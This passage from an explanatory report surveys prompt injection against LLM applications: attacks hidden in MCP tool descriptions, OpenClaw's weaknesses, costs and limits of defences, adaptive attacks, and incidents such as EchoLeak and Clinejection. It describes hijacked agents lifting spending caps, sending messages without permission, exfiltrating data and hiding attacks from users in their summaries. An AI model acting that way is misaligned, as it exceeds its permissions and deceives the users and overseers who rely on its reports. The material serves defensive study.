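The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server offers tools, each with a written description. An MCP client is the application that passes these descriptions to the model and carries out its tool calls. The refund assistant could use MCP to reach the ticket system through a server that a stranger wrote. This saves the firm work but adds another source of untrusted text, because an attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description. The model reads the description when deciding which tool to call, so the attack can start before any tool has run. A server's owner can also change a harmless tool after the user has approved it.

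Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, compared seven MCP clients. They considered a client low-risk if it kept instructions apart from tool output, asked a person before acting and limited chains of automatic tool calls. Past severe vulnerabilities raised a client's risk rating. They rated Claude Desktop and Claude Code low to medium, Gemini CLI medium, Cursor and Continue medium to high, and Cline high. These ratings are judgements rather than failure rates, and they are based largely on published reports.

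Langflow, a visual tool for assembling LLM applications, got the widest rating, from low to high. Users can add components that filter incoming text, but without them, untrusted text can easily gain the authority of a system instruction. A ready-made flow from someone else may also contain hidden instructions. Protection can therefore vary widely between builders who use the same tool.

A cautious default can also become less effective over time. Cursor, a code editor, asks for approval before it runs terminal commands. Huang and colleagues note that people tire of clicking and approve commands in batches, which lets a malicious one through. The clerk might approve a long queue of refunds the same way.

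#### Applications that an AI wrote

The firm might have asked a coding agent to write the whole assistant. The agent would then choose how users log in, how the application checks input and which software libraries it uses. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), an experiment on 400 AI-generated web applications, points out that these choices determine how secure the application is, and that often nobody reads the code.

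The researchers kept the functional part of each prompt the same and varied whether it also included security requirements. Adding them takes almost no effort, but a builder has to think of doing so. The researchers also looked for side effects and traced an exposure to the agent's choice of libraries, not to the security requirements. The experiment counted weaknesses that automatic scanners report. An application could pass those scans and still let a ticket override the shop's rules.

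### What security advisories leave out

Developers who build applications from other people's packages depend on security advisories, public notices that identify vulnerable versions. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's advisory database for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain". They found 295 advisories, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that affected 133 packages. About a fifth of the listed vulnerabilities had no fix when they collected the data.

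The advisories have fields for the package, its versions, the severity and the type of programming flaw, but none for LLM involvement, so the researchers had to read each package's documentation. They judged that 84 packages existed mainly to run or coordinate LLMs, 16 often supported LLM systems and 33 had little to do with them.

Two people then labelled 100 advisories, drawn at random from the first two groups, using a list of LLM risks from the security organisation OWASP. Prompt injection applied to 18 advisories and excessive agency (giving a model too much power to act) applied to 20, including ten that had both labels. The most common label was supply chain, which covers flaws in the packages and services around a model and applied to 44.

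Most of the underlying flaws were old ones, such as software that runs untrusted text as a command. One advisory for spacy-llm, a language-processing package, correctly records a code injection flaw, but the standard label omits that the flaw can be triggered through prompt templates and generated text. A builder who reads only the label could fix or dismiss the flaw without realising that text in a prompt might trigger it.

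Advisories cover only flaws that somebody found and disclosed in a published package, so the 18 advisories do not mean that 18 per cent of LLM applications are vulnerable to prompt injection. The refund assistant is a private application, and if its model follows instructions in a ticket, there may be no faulty package to report.

An earlier study suggests that known flaws also last a long time. *Security in the Wild* (Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, 2025) analysed 50 advisories up to June 2025, 21 on popular LLM applications and 29 on frameworks for running models locally, such as vLLM and llama.cpp. The time from the first vulnerable release to the fixed one averaged 234 days for applications and 504 for frameworks. A few very slow fixes raised the average for applications, where the median was 41 days, whereas long delays were typical of frameworks, where the median was 398.5 days.

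These figures probably overstate some delays. If an advisory didn't record when a flaw first appeared, the researchers assumed the flaw had been there since the project's first release. They also saw no automated security checks in the projects' build pipelines, where a test could have stopped a faulty version before release.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that attracted wide interest in early 2026. People message it through services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and it acts on their own computers. A central program, the gateway, sends the chat history and the list of permitted tools to a model. The model can then run commands, control a browser and work with files until it finishes the task.

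OpenClaw's documentation assumes one trusted operator per gateway and warns that the software is not a security boundary between hostile users. It recommends separate gateways and credentials for people who don't trust each other, ideally on separate machines or operating-system accounts. But this warning is mainly about who gives the assistant orders, and even a single trusted owner receives emails and opens web pages that strangers wrote.

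Eykholt and colleagues analysed OpenClaw's code as of February 2026 and found many defences. It used lists of approved people and tools, required new devices to pair with the gateway, and could run tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do. But by default the main session ran outside the sandbox, typically with all the owner's privileges. An injected instruction could in theory change OpenClaw's own settings or code and switch off its protections.

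The defences were also hard to configure. Rules could apply to the whole system, one agent, one session or one tool, and the precedence between them was complicated. An automatic audit could miss a rule that was valid but didn't match what the owner wanted.

OpenClaw's users run it on their own machines, so nobody has an exact count, but it clearly spread beyond security experts. By June, researchers had published *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026). Another study, *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), collected problems from Reddit posts and GitHub issues. One person who had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram reported that, without permission, "it started to send messages in my Discord and Instagram." Other reports described exposed gateways, weak authentication and permissive defaults.

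Injection made up 16.7 per cent of the weaknesses the researchers could classify. The Reddit posts tended to discuss prompt injection itself, while the GitHub issues were more often about faulty input checks. At least some users therefore knew about the threat, although people who post about security problems are not a typical sample of users.

OpenClaw's design also spread into other products. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested one of them, QClaw. Attacks that gathered basic information about the system succeeded in all 14 tests, attempts to move to other machines in 8 of 12, and attempts to gain initial access in only 3 of 11. QClaw's developers may have introduced some of these weaknesses themselves.

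The OpenClaw project fixed some faults quickly, including an ordinary software bug that a patch could remove. Before version 2026.1.29, OpenClaw accepted a gateway address from a web link and connected to it without asking, so one click could let an attacker run code on the owner's computer.

Preventing injected instructions from changing OpenClaw's settings has been harder. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes one way this could happen. Developers manually maintained a list of settings the model must not change. They added new settings to the software but not to the list, so a hijacked model with access to the owner's gateway tool could make lasting changes to how OpenClaw ran commands or forwarded credentials.

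OpenClaw's documentation now includes a security audit command, a page on prompt injection and ready-made configurations that keep the gateway local and restrict its tools. These make protection easier, but owners still have to look for it and run the audit or copy the configuration. Eykholt and colleagues would rather give builders hardened sandboxes they can add with a simple call, so securing an agent doesn't require expertise in prompt injection.

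## What do safeguards cost an application builder, and how well do they work?

Suppose the two-person firm has a week to secure the refund assistant already running on the shop's help desk. It could add warnings to the system prompt, install a model that looks for attacks, or have the clerk approve refunds. It could also check refunds in ordinary code, cut the assistant's permissions, or redesign it so that tickets can't influence the refund tool. Because the assistant's job is so narrow, ordinary code and tight permissions probably give the most protection for the money. Warnings and detectors are quicker to add and stop many known attacks, but attackers who keep adapting often get past them.

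Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, compared the costs of several safeguards on the same tasks. They used AgentDyn, a test with 560 injection cases in which an agent shops, works on code or handles daily chores, and ran it on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| Safeguard | What it does | Attack success rate | Users' tasks finished under attack | Seconds per task | Token cost (no safeguard = 1) |
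|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% | 35.4% | 54 | 1.00 |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text in the prompt | 48.2% | 35.2% | 74 | 1.06 |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 34.8% | 38.4% | 66 | 0.95 |
| ProtectAI | Detects and removes suspicious tool output | 1.4% | 0.9% | 101 | 1.46 |
| PIGuard | Detects and removes suspicious tool output | 1.4% | 3.2% | 118 | 1.83 |
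| Tool Filter | Switches off tools the task doesn't seem to need | 5.9% | 5.4% | 25 | 0.05 |
| DRIFT | Holds the agent to a plan and checks departures from it | 3.6% | 19.1% | 237 | 1.28 |
| CaMeL | Has the model write a program before it reads untrusted text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 212 | 2.00 |
| ActGuard | Traces suspicious tool calls to the text that caused them | 2.1% | 47.5% | 106 | 1.26 |

Most of the safeguards that stopped nearly every attack also prevented nearly all legitimate work. Tool Filter appears to use few resources because the agent gave up early. ActGuard has the best combination of scores, but Wang and colleagues designed it and chose a test that suits it. That test, AgentDyn, has long tasks containing legitimate instructions from third parties, which detectors may delete and fixed plans can't anticipate. On AgentDojo's shorter tasks, DRIFT did about as well as ActGuard.

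### Stronger system prompts

The cheapest safeguard is a few more sentences in the system prompt. McCauley and colleagues measured their effect by running IH-Benchmark's tool scenarios with no warning about tool output, with a brief instruction to treat it as untrusted, and with a detailed warning about prompt injection. Average compliance with the user's instructions rose from 63.4 to 69.3 and then 76.2 per cent. The average hides very different responses to the same text:

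| Model | No warning | Brief warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (reasoning) | 84.2% | 95.4% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 92.8% | 98.5% |
| GLM 5 | 61.4% | 70.9% | 83.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.1% | 51.3% | 68.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 31.6% | 31.1% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 31.0% | 63.7% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.6% | 32.4% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.5% |

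Grok and Nova scored about the same without the warning but more than fifty points apart with it, so a builder can't tell from a model's initial score whether a warning will help. A plausible explanation is that Grok can already distinguish the user's instructions from planted ones but doesn't act on the difference until reminded, while Qwen can't distinguish them, so a reminder doesn't help. The warning is well worth adding for a firm that built on Gemma, but a firm that built on Qwen would do better to change the model.

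Warnings also made models less sensitive to how forcefully an attacker phrases the planted text. Without a warning, average compliance was 14.8 points lower with the most forceful phrasing than with the plainest. The detailed warning cut that gap to 7.9 points. The wording of the user's request also matters a little. Models complied 71.6 per cent of the time when the user described the result they wanted and 67.7 per cent when the user named the tool to use, possibly because a stated goal gives the model a clearer task to return to.

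Clauses that reject attempts to override a rule raised average compliance from 78.3 to 93.2 per cent when users challenged the system prompt directly. Adding a scripted refusal lowered the average to 85.0 per cent, and DeepSeek V3.1's compliance fell from 88.6 to 41.1 per cent. However, responses in that version passed only if they also contained the scripted refusal, so the drop doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often.

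Other prompt techniques are less promising. Delimiters, which mark off untrusted text, made no difference in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), where an agent built on GPT-5.1 withstood 2.7 per cent of attacks with or without them. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced hand-written warnings with five artificial tokens, whose vectors they optimised to make a model ignore planted instructions. On four small open-weight models, the tokens cut the success rate of hand-written attacks to 0.24 per cent, while other prompt methods left it above 11 per cent. Computer-optimised attacks still succeeded 48.8 per cent of the time, down from 95.2 per cent.

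The optimisation takes an hour on four Nvidia A100 chips, and a developer could publish the tokens with the weights. A builder could then add the tokens when the assistant reads tickets and leave them out when it reads only trusted text.

### Detection models and false alarms

A detector is an input classifier that looks for attacks, and the application blocks or deletes whatever it flags. It costs little to run. In the experiments for *AgentBouncer* (2026), a single query to the Llama Guard classifier added negligible time and cost.

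False alarms are the larger burden. If 100,000 tickets include ten attacks, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless tickets produces about 1,000 false alarms and at most ten real ones. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) points out that frequent false alarms frustrate users, create needless investigations and can lead the owner to abandon the detector. It also criticises papers that report only how well a detector ranks suspicious text above harmless text. A shop must choose a threshold for blocking tickets, and a detector with a good ranking score can still make many mistakes at any threshold.

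False alarms can also stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites an AgentDojo result in which adding a detector cut the share of tasks GPT-4o completed from 69.0 to 41.5 per cent, even though no attack was present. The completion rate fell because the detector deleted text the agent needed. GPT-4o is an old model, but a better one would be missing the same text.

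Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, investigated why detectors reject harmless text. They ran five detectors on ordinary harmless prompts, then on 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, such as "override". Finally, they removed those words:

| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts rejected | Rejected with attack-like words | Rejected after removing the words |
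|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the detectors react to surface features rather than intent. The last column strongly supports this for ProtectAI but only weakly for Lakera Guard, which still rejected nearly half of the prompts after the words were removed, so something else in those prompts must have triggered it. Whatever the cause, this is a problem for the shop because customers do write things like "please ignore my previous message, I found the receipt".

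Li and colleagues found a similar shortcut in models hardened through training. They put two harmless questions in one prompt. On a general-knowledge test, a Llama 3 model with StruQ training refused the second question 90 per cent of the time, up from 4 per cent before the training. It refused the first question only 6 per cent of the time. A Mistral model with SecAlign training behaved similarly. Both methods are early, and Meta-SecAlign's designers later changed the training to avoid this problem. A builder who adopts a hardened model should still test it on tickets that contain two requests.

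#### Checking actions instead of text

Some safeguards use a model to inspect what the assistant is about to do. This avoids many false alarms, because a ticket with odd wording does no harm if the assistant only drafts a polite reply. It is slower, though, since each check may need another model to run:

- *AgentBouncer* has a model judge critical system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. This added $0.0036 to an average coding task, or 38 per cent, and raised the time from 60 to 108 seconds. An earlier system, AgentSentinel, called a model 64 times per task and more than quadrupled both cost and time.
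- *AgentVisor* (2026) audits each proposed action. Tasks took about 1.4 times as long in normal use and 1.7 to 2.3 times as long under attack, when the agent had to redo a step.
- *AttriGuard* (2026) tests whether untrusted text caused a tool call. Tasks took 32 to 41 seconds, about three times as long as without it.

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) gives similar estimates for small open models. A second model that reviews each answer can double the computing time, and generating several answers and voting on them multiplies it by three to five.

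Safeguards are rarely too expensive to use. At *AgentBouncer*'s price, 100,000 tasks would cost an extra $360. The delay matters more in a live chat, where a customer may leave, than for overnight tickets, where the shop can wait another minute.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these protection figures come from fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. A program writes several attack texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the best texts to write the next batch. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

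The original evaluations of most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. With spotlighting and sandwiching, AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The success rate was above 90 per cent against the detectors Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71 per cent against PIGuard. Training did not help much either, as the success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2 to 96 per cent when the attacks were adapted.

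MELON, a cleverer defence, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from planted text. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still succeeded 76 per cent of the time without using any knowledge of how MELON works. The success rate rose to 95 per cent when the attacking program was given MELON's design and could write instructions that applied only in the real run.

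Some of these attacks had advantages that real attackers may lack. Nasr and colleagues set no limit on computing power, and their program received each detector's confidence score after every attempt, which someone writing to a help desk would not. But anyone can download several of these detectors and practice attacking them at home. The human attackers, who had only limited information and feedback, eventually succeeded in every case the researchers evaluated.

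Attackers who see only the outcome of each attempt do less well, at least on a modest budget. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks averaged a 41.8 per cent success rate against several defences on the small model Qwen3 4B, up from 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks. The increase on Llama 3.1 8B was 11.5 percentage points.

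Newer models are still vulnerable. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to attack a range of models. Gemini 4 Argon was also the most resistant, withstanding 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times and 66 per cent at the largest budget. In a smaller experiment, the researchers attacked Gemini Flash 3.6 through Google's commercial service, with all the service's defences on, and found working injections in 6 of 80 cases within 25 queries.

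The number of attempts therefore matters a great deal, and a builder can influence it. Every attempt on the refund assistant is a ticket from a customer's account, so the shop can limit tickets per account and investigate customers whose tickets keep triggering blocked refunds. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one part of a defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

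### Output checks in ordinary code

Ordinary code can inspect a reply or a tool call after the model has produced it, and it applies the same rule however persuasive the ticket was. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) appears to show how much better this works than asking the model to protect itself. The researchers put three secrets in the system prompt of a Gemini 2.5 Pro chatbot and had another copy of the model try to extract them. The attacker wrote ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, developing the most successful ones further.

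They tested nine configurations, including one with no defence, which broke almost at once. The table gives the round in which a reply first revealed nearly everything:

| Defence | Round of serious leak |
|---|---|
| Filter on incoming messages | 39 |
| Rules such as "never reveal credentials" | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's text | 84 |
| Sections labelled by priority | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
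| Filter on outgoing replies | none in 500 |
| All of these combined | none in 500 |

The remaining configuration combined every defence except the filter on replies. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, but none scored high enough to indicate a complete secret. Several weak defences together did much better than any of them alone. The test also shows that a short trial can mislead, since putting security rules at both ends of the prompt had allowed only trivial leaks after 25 rounds.

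The paper's main claim is that none of 15,000 attacks caused a leak when replies were filtered, though it describes six runs of 5,000, which would total 30,000. The result is nearly circular because the filter blocks replies that contain exact pieces of the system prompt, and the researchers counted only such replies as leaks. A secret spelled backwards or in code would have passed the filter and gone uncounted, a weakness the paper acknowledges. Most of its authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper advises restricting sensitive AI systems to trusted staff until tools "like Swept AI" have verified their safeguards.

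The experiment also covers only leaked secrets, which a builder can avoid more simply by keeping passwords out of the prompt. The principle is still sound for refunds, and the check is easier to make complete because a refund call has an order number, an amount and an account to pay, while a leaked password can take many forms. Besides checking the warehouse record, code can confirm that the amount doesn't exceed the price paid and that the money goes back to the original card.

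A database lookup takes very little time compared with running a model. Most of the cost is the programmer's time connecting the warehouse system and writing rules for partial returns, exchanges and lost parcels. Rules can't cover decisions that need judgement, such as whether to make a goodwill payment to a loyal customer.

### Human confirmation

The firm can send those cases to the clerk for approval. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this effective in theory but warns that it removes much of the benefit of automation, and that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

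Both problems depend largely on the number of requests. If the shop paid 300 refunds a day and the clerk took 30 seconds to check each one, approvals would take two and a half hours, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end. If code first cleared the 270 that matched the warehouse records, checking the other 30 would take 15 minutes. The clerk also needs to see those records and the original ticket, not just the assistant's summary.

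### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. For the refund assistant, that could mean a payment account that can't send more than £100 at a time, no access to other customers' orders, and no way to contact outside servers.

Safeguards can run with little delay and little effect on how many tasks an agent completes. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* tested Argus, which works at the operating-system level. Argus blocks individual programs or network connections while the agent continues its task. It took about 21 milliseconds to start and lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 0.7 percentage points across four models. In the *AgentBouncer* experiments, rule-based checks on a coding agent also added almost no time and no model costs.

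Tool Filter also restricts an agent's tools, but it performed poorly because it chooses them anew for each task, before the agent has discovered what the task involves. On AgentDyn, it often removed a tool the agent needed later. The two-person firm can choose its agent's tools once, knowing how refunds work. A general-purpose assistant such as OpenClaw is much harder to restrict, because its owner might ask for almost anything.

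Engineering effort is harder to quantify because these papers report seconds and tokens but not programmers' hours. The firm saved a week by not setting up a restricted payment account, but spending that week on the account would probably have improved security more than a month of prompt writing.

### Keeping untrusted text away from tool decisions

The most thorough approach is to design the application so that untrusted text can't determine its actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the rule that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs, several of which would suit the refund assistant.

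In the plan-then-execute design, the model selects which tools to call before it reads any tickets. If the clerk asks for summaries, the plan contains no refund, and a ticket can't add one. But if the plan includes refunds, a ticket might influence the amount or the recipient.

A stricter version uses two models. A quarantined model with no tools reads the ticket and fills in a form with an order number and a reason from a fixed list. Ordinary code checks the form, and a privileged model with tools acts on it without seeing the ticket. A malicious customer can still make the quarantined model enter the wrong reason, but the same customer could lie about the reason anyway. If the privileged model has to pass on free text, such as an address, it can use a placeholder that other software replaces with the real text.

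CaMeL takes this further by having the model write a short program that specifies every step in advance. Another design, the action selector, lets a model choose only from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order, and never shows it the result. Context minimisation addresses attacks from the user. For example, a car dealer's chatbot could turn a customer's message into a database search, then delete the message before writing the answer, so that a demand for a huge discount can't affect the answer.

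These designs make agents less flexible. On AgentDyn, CaMeL stopped every attack but finished none of the users' tasks under attack, while taking about four times as long as an unprotected agent and using twice the tokens. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to planning in advance. A complete plan made at the start matched what the task required only 10 to 16 per cent of the time, even without an attack, whereas predicting one step ahead worked 59 to 72 per cent of the time. Agents do better on AgentDyn when they change course in response to what they read, and isolation removes that ability.

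Refunds follow much the same steps every time, so the assistant would lose little by adopting one of these designs. But the firm would have to rebuild an application it has already delivered, which is a strong reason to choose such a design while the product is still a prototype. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees.

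### When a safeguard pays for itself

A safeguard can be worth its price without being worth it to the builder. The following calculation uses invented numbers. An application processes 100,000 inputs, of which $n=10$ are attacks. Each successful attack costs $L=\$5{,}000$. A safeguard costing \$8,000 lowers the chance of success from $p_0=0.5$ to $p_1=0.1$, so that one attack is likely to succeed instead of five:

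$$\text{loss prevented}=n\,(p_0-p_1)\,L=10\times 0.4\times \$5{,}000=\$20{,}000$$

Taken together, the people affected gain \$12,000. But if the builder bears only 20 per cent of the losses, it saves \$4,000 and spends \$8,000, so on financial grounds it won't buy the safeguard. It would need to bear at least 40 per cent of the losses to break even. Changing one part of the example at a time gives quite different answers:

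| Change | Loss prevented | Total cost | Builder's saving | Worth it overall? | Does the builder buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | yes | no |
| Builder bears 50% of losses | $20,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 | yes | yes |
| 25 attacks instead of 10 | $50,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 | yes | yes |
| Attackers adapt, so success falls only to 40% | $5,000 | $8,000 | $1,000 | no | no |
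| Each success costs $500 | $2,000 | $8,000 | $400 | no | no |
| 1% of harmless inputs cause false alarms, at $2 each | $20,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 | yes | no |
| 9.1% of harmless inputs cause false alarms, at $2 each | $20,000 | $26,200 | $4,000 | no | no |
| A check in code costs $1,000 and stops every attack | $25,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | yes | yes |

The row on adaptation is the most worrying for detector vendors, because a product that does very well against fixed attacks loses most of its value if attackers learn to get round it. The published tests suggest that determined attackers can. The row with \$500 losses shows why permissions should come first. A firm that has already capped each refund has much less to gain from further safeguards and may reasonably decide not to buy them.

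The 9.1 per cent in the table is the rate at which Lakera Guard rejected ordinary harmless prompts in Li and colleagues' test, though the rate for real tickets could be very different. Those false alarms would cost about \$18,200, and the shop's clerks would probably deal with them, not the builder. If the builder bore half of the attack losses, it would install the detector, spending \$8,000 to save \$10,000, even though the detector would cost more overall than it saved.

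A real builder would also have to guess most of these numbers. The number of attacks is especially uncertain, because a firm that doesn't log blocked or unusual refunds may never find out about attempts. With the other figures unchanged, a builder that bears 20 per cent of the losses should buy the safeguard if it expects more than 20 attacks. A builder that has never noticed an attack will probably expect fewer.

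## What happens to users and third parties when an override succeeds?

If the refund assistant could only write summaries, the malicious ticket might mislead the clerk but couldn't move money. Each tool the firm adds gives a successful attacker another option, and a stored password or access token can extend the damage to systems the firm never meant to connect.

### What a hijacked assistant can do

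An application without tools can still give false answers. An instruction in a ticket might make the assistant's summary describe a worn jacket as faulty, and the clerk might then approve a refund because of it. People other than the user can also lose out. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the web, reports 48 planted instructions that promote a job candidate to automated screening systems. If such a system complies, the employer gets a misleading ranking, and a better candidate may miss an interview without learning that an AI was involved.

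An assistant that can read private records can disclose them. The refund assistant looks up orders, so an attacker might get it to put another customer's address in a reply. If the assistant can also send messages or make payments, the attacker can act in the shop's name.

Spending limits help only if the assistant can't change them. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine out of ten frontier models bypassed policies set by the user and lifted spending caps. This was a demonstration and nobody lost savings, but it is still a good reason to set the shop's £100 limit at the payment provider, where the assistant can't raise it.

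#### Credentials within reach

Builders may not know everything their agent can reach. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents on GitHub, where outsiders can report bugs and propose changes to a project's code. Some projects run an agent automatically on each proposal. The researchers created real but temporary projects and submitted malicious proposals to them. They tried eleven attacks on five set-ups using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and at least one severe attack worked against every provider.

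One attack used an access token that a standard GitHub component leaves in a file on the machine where the agent runs. Nobody had given the agent this token as a tool, but the agent could read the file. Simulated tests are poor at finding such problems because the simulated machine doesn't contain the file. The researchers compared their live results with predictions from three simulators. Of 14 attack routes that worked live, AgentDojo predicted that ten would fail, and the other two predicted that all 14 would.

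Other attacks caused models to give an outsider's text higher priority. Coding agents look for a file of project instructions and treat it as coming from the operator. An attacker could include such a file in a proposed change, and the agent would load it before reviewing the change, even though no maintainer had accepted the file.

Isbarov and colleagues tested only projects where agents run without a person approving each run. They also changed a setting for Google's agent so that outside proposals could reach the project's secrets. The results therefore apply only to fully automated projects. A successful attack can harm everyone who later installs the software, including people who have never used an AI agent.

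### Concealment

A hijacked assistant may tell its user that everything went normally. Gray Swan's Arena competition accounted for this by requiring attacks to pass two checks in 32 of its 41 scenarios. A program looked for the harmful action among the assistant's tool calls or computer actions, and a second judge scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether the reply hid the attack. Every score had to exceed 7. Seven other scenarios required only the harmful action, and the remaining two judged only the reply.

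In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The summary looks normal, so the user has no reason to check the inbox for the missing message.

Because of this rule, the Arena's success rates leave out many hijackings. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its reply also passed the second check in about 53 per cent of those cases, which gives its published success rate of 8.5 per cent. After a harmful action, only 24 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's replies passed, so they were more likely than Gemini's to give the user some clue. The judge checked only whether replies contained clues, and no ordinary users took part, so the results don't show whether a busy user would notice them.

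Most agents also keep a record of their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Sometimes the user's own records show no trace of the attack. ShadowLeak, a flaw that researchers demonstrated in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature in 2025, let a crafted email direct the agent to send data from the user's inbox to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the request came from the service's own servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser or the employer's security monitoring. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

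Proving the cause is harder still. Suppose the shop notices the £400 refund and finds the ticket. Its payment records show that its authorised assistant issued the refund, but an ordinary mistake by the model would leave the same record. The shop could give the assistant the ticket again, but a model's output can vary from run to run. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many did not work reliably. A failed rerun therefore wouldn't rule out the ticket as the cause, and a successful one would show only that the ticket could have caused the refund.

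The best evidence would be the complete input and tool calls from the original run. In the refund case, these exist only if the two-person firm saved them. The clerk and the shop's customers would have to ask the firm for evidence that its own product had failed.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

The best-known cases of prompt injection differ in whether a real attacker was involved and whether anyone lost anything, but reports often describe researchers' demonstrations and criminals' thefts in similar terms.

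#### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's emails and files. An attacker needed only to send an employee an email worded like normal business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow its hidden instructions and include confidential data in its reply. The employee's software then sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

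The email also instructed Copilot not to mention it. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, a month before it became public, and customers didn't have to install anything.

Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. These scores measure how serious an attack could be, not the damage it caused. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is true in the sense that it worked on a real product, but Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. That is reassuring, though victims would also have difficulty reporting an attack that hides itself this well.

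#### Cline

Cline publishes an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. In December 2025, its developers added a bot that sorted bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the bot could run commands on the machine that processed the reports. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, privately reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. On 9 February, he made it public in *Clinejection* (2026).

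Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and started replacing its credentials. But according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), Cline deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line program. On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish an unauthorised version that also installed OpenClaw on users' machines. This version was available for about eight hours.

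The bot used Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the Arena, but this was little help in a carelessly designed application. When Khan tried the attack on a copy of the project, Claude followed the planted instruction every time. The application made this easier by inserting the title of each bug report directly into the prompt, among Cline's own instructions. The bot had limited permissions on GitHub, but it shared temporary storage with the process that published new versions, and that process held the publishing tokens.

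*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, but the number of people affected may differ because some downloads may have been automatic. According to Cline, the attacker added no malicious code and took no user data, so the known harm was limited to unwanted software and the work of removing it. An attacker with the same token could have distributed malware. The allegedly harmed parties listed in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* include Cline's users and software developers, most of whom had probably never filed a bug report with the bot.

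Prompt injection was probably the first step. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the shared storage between 31 January and 3 February, and considered the bot the most obvious way in, but could not confirm it. In its account, Cline explains how the flaw exposed its tokens but does not identify who took this one.

#### Grok and Bankr

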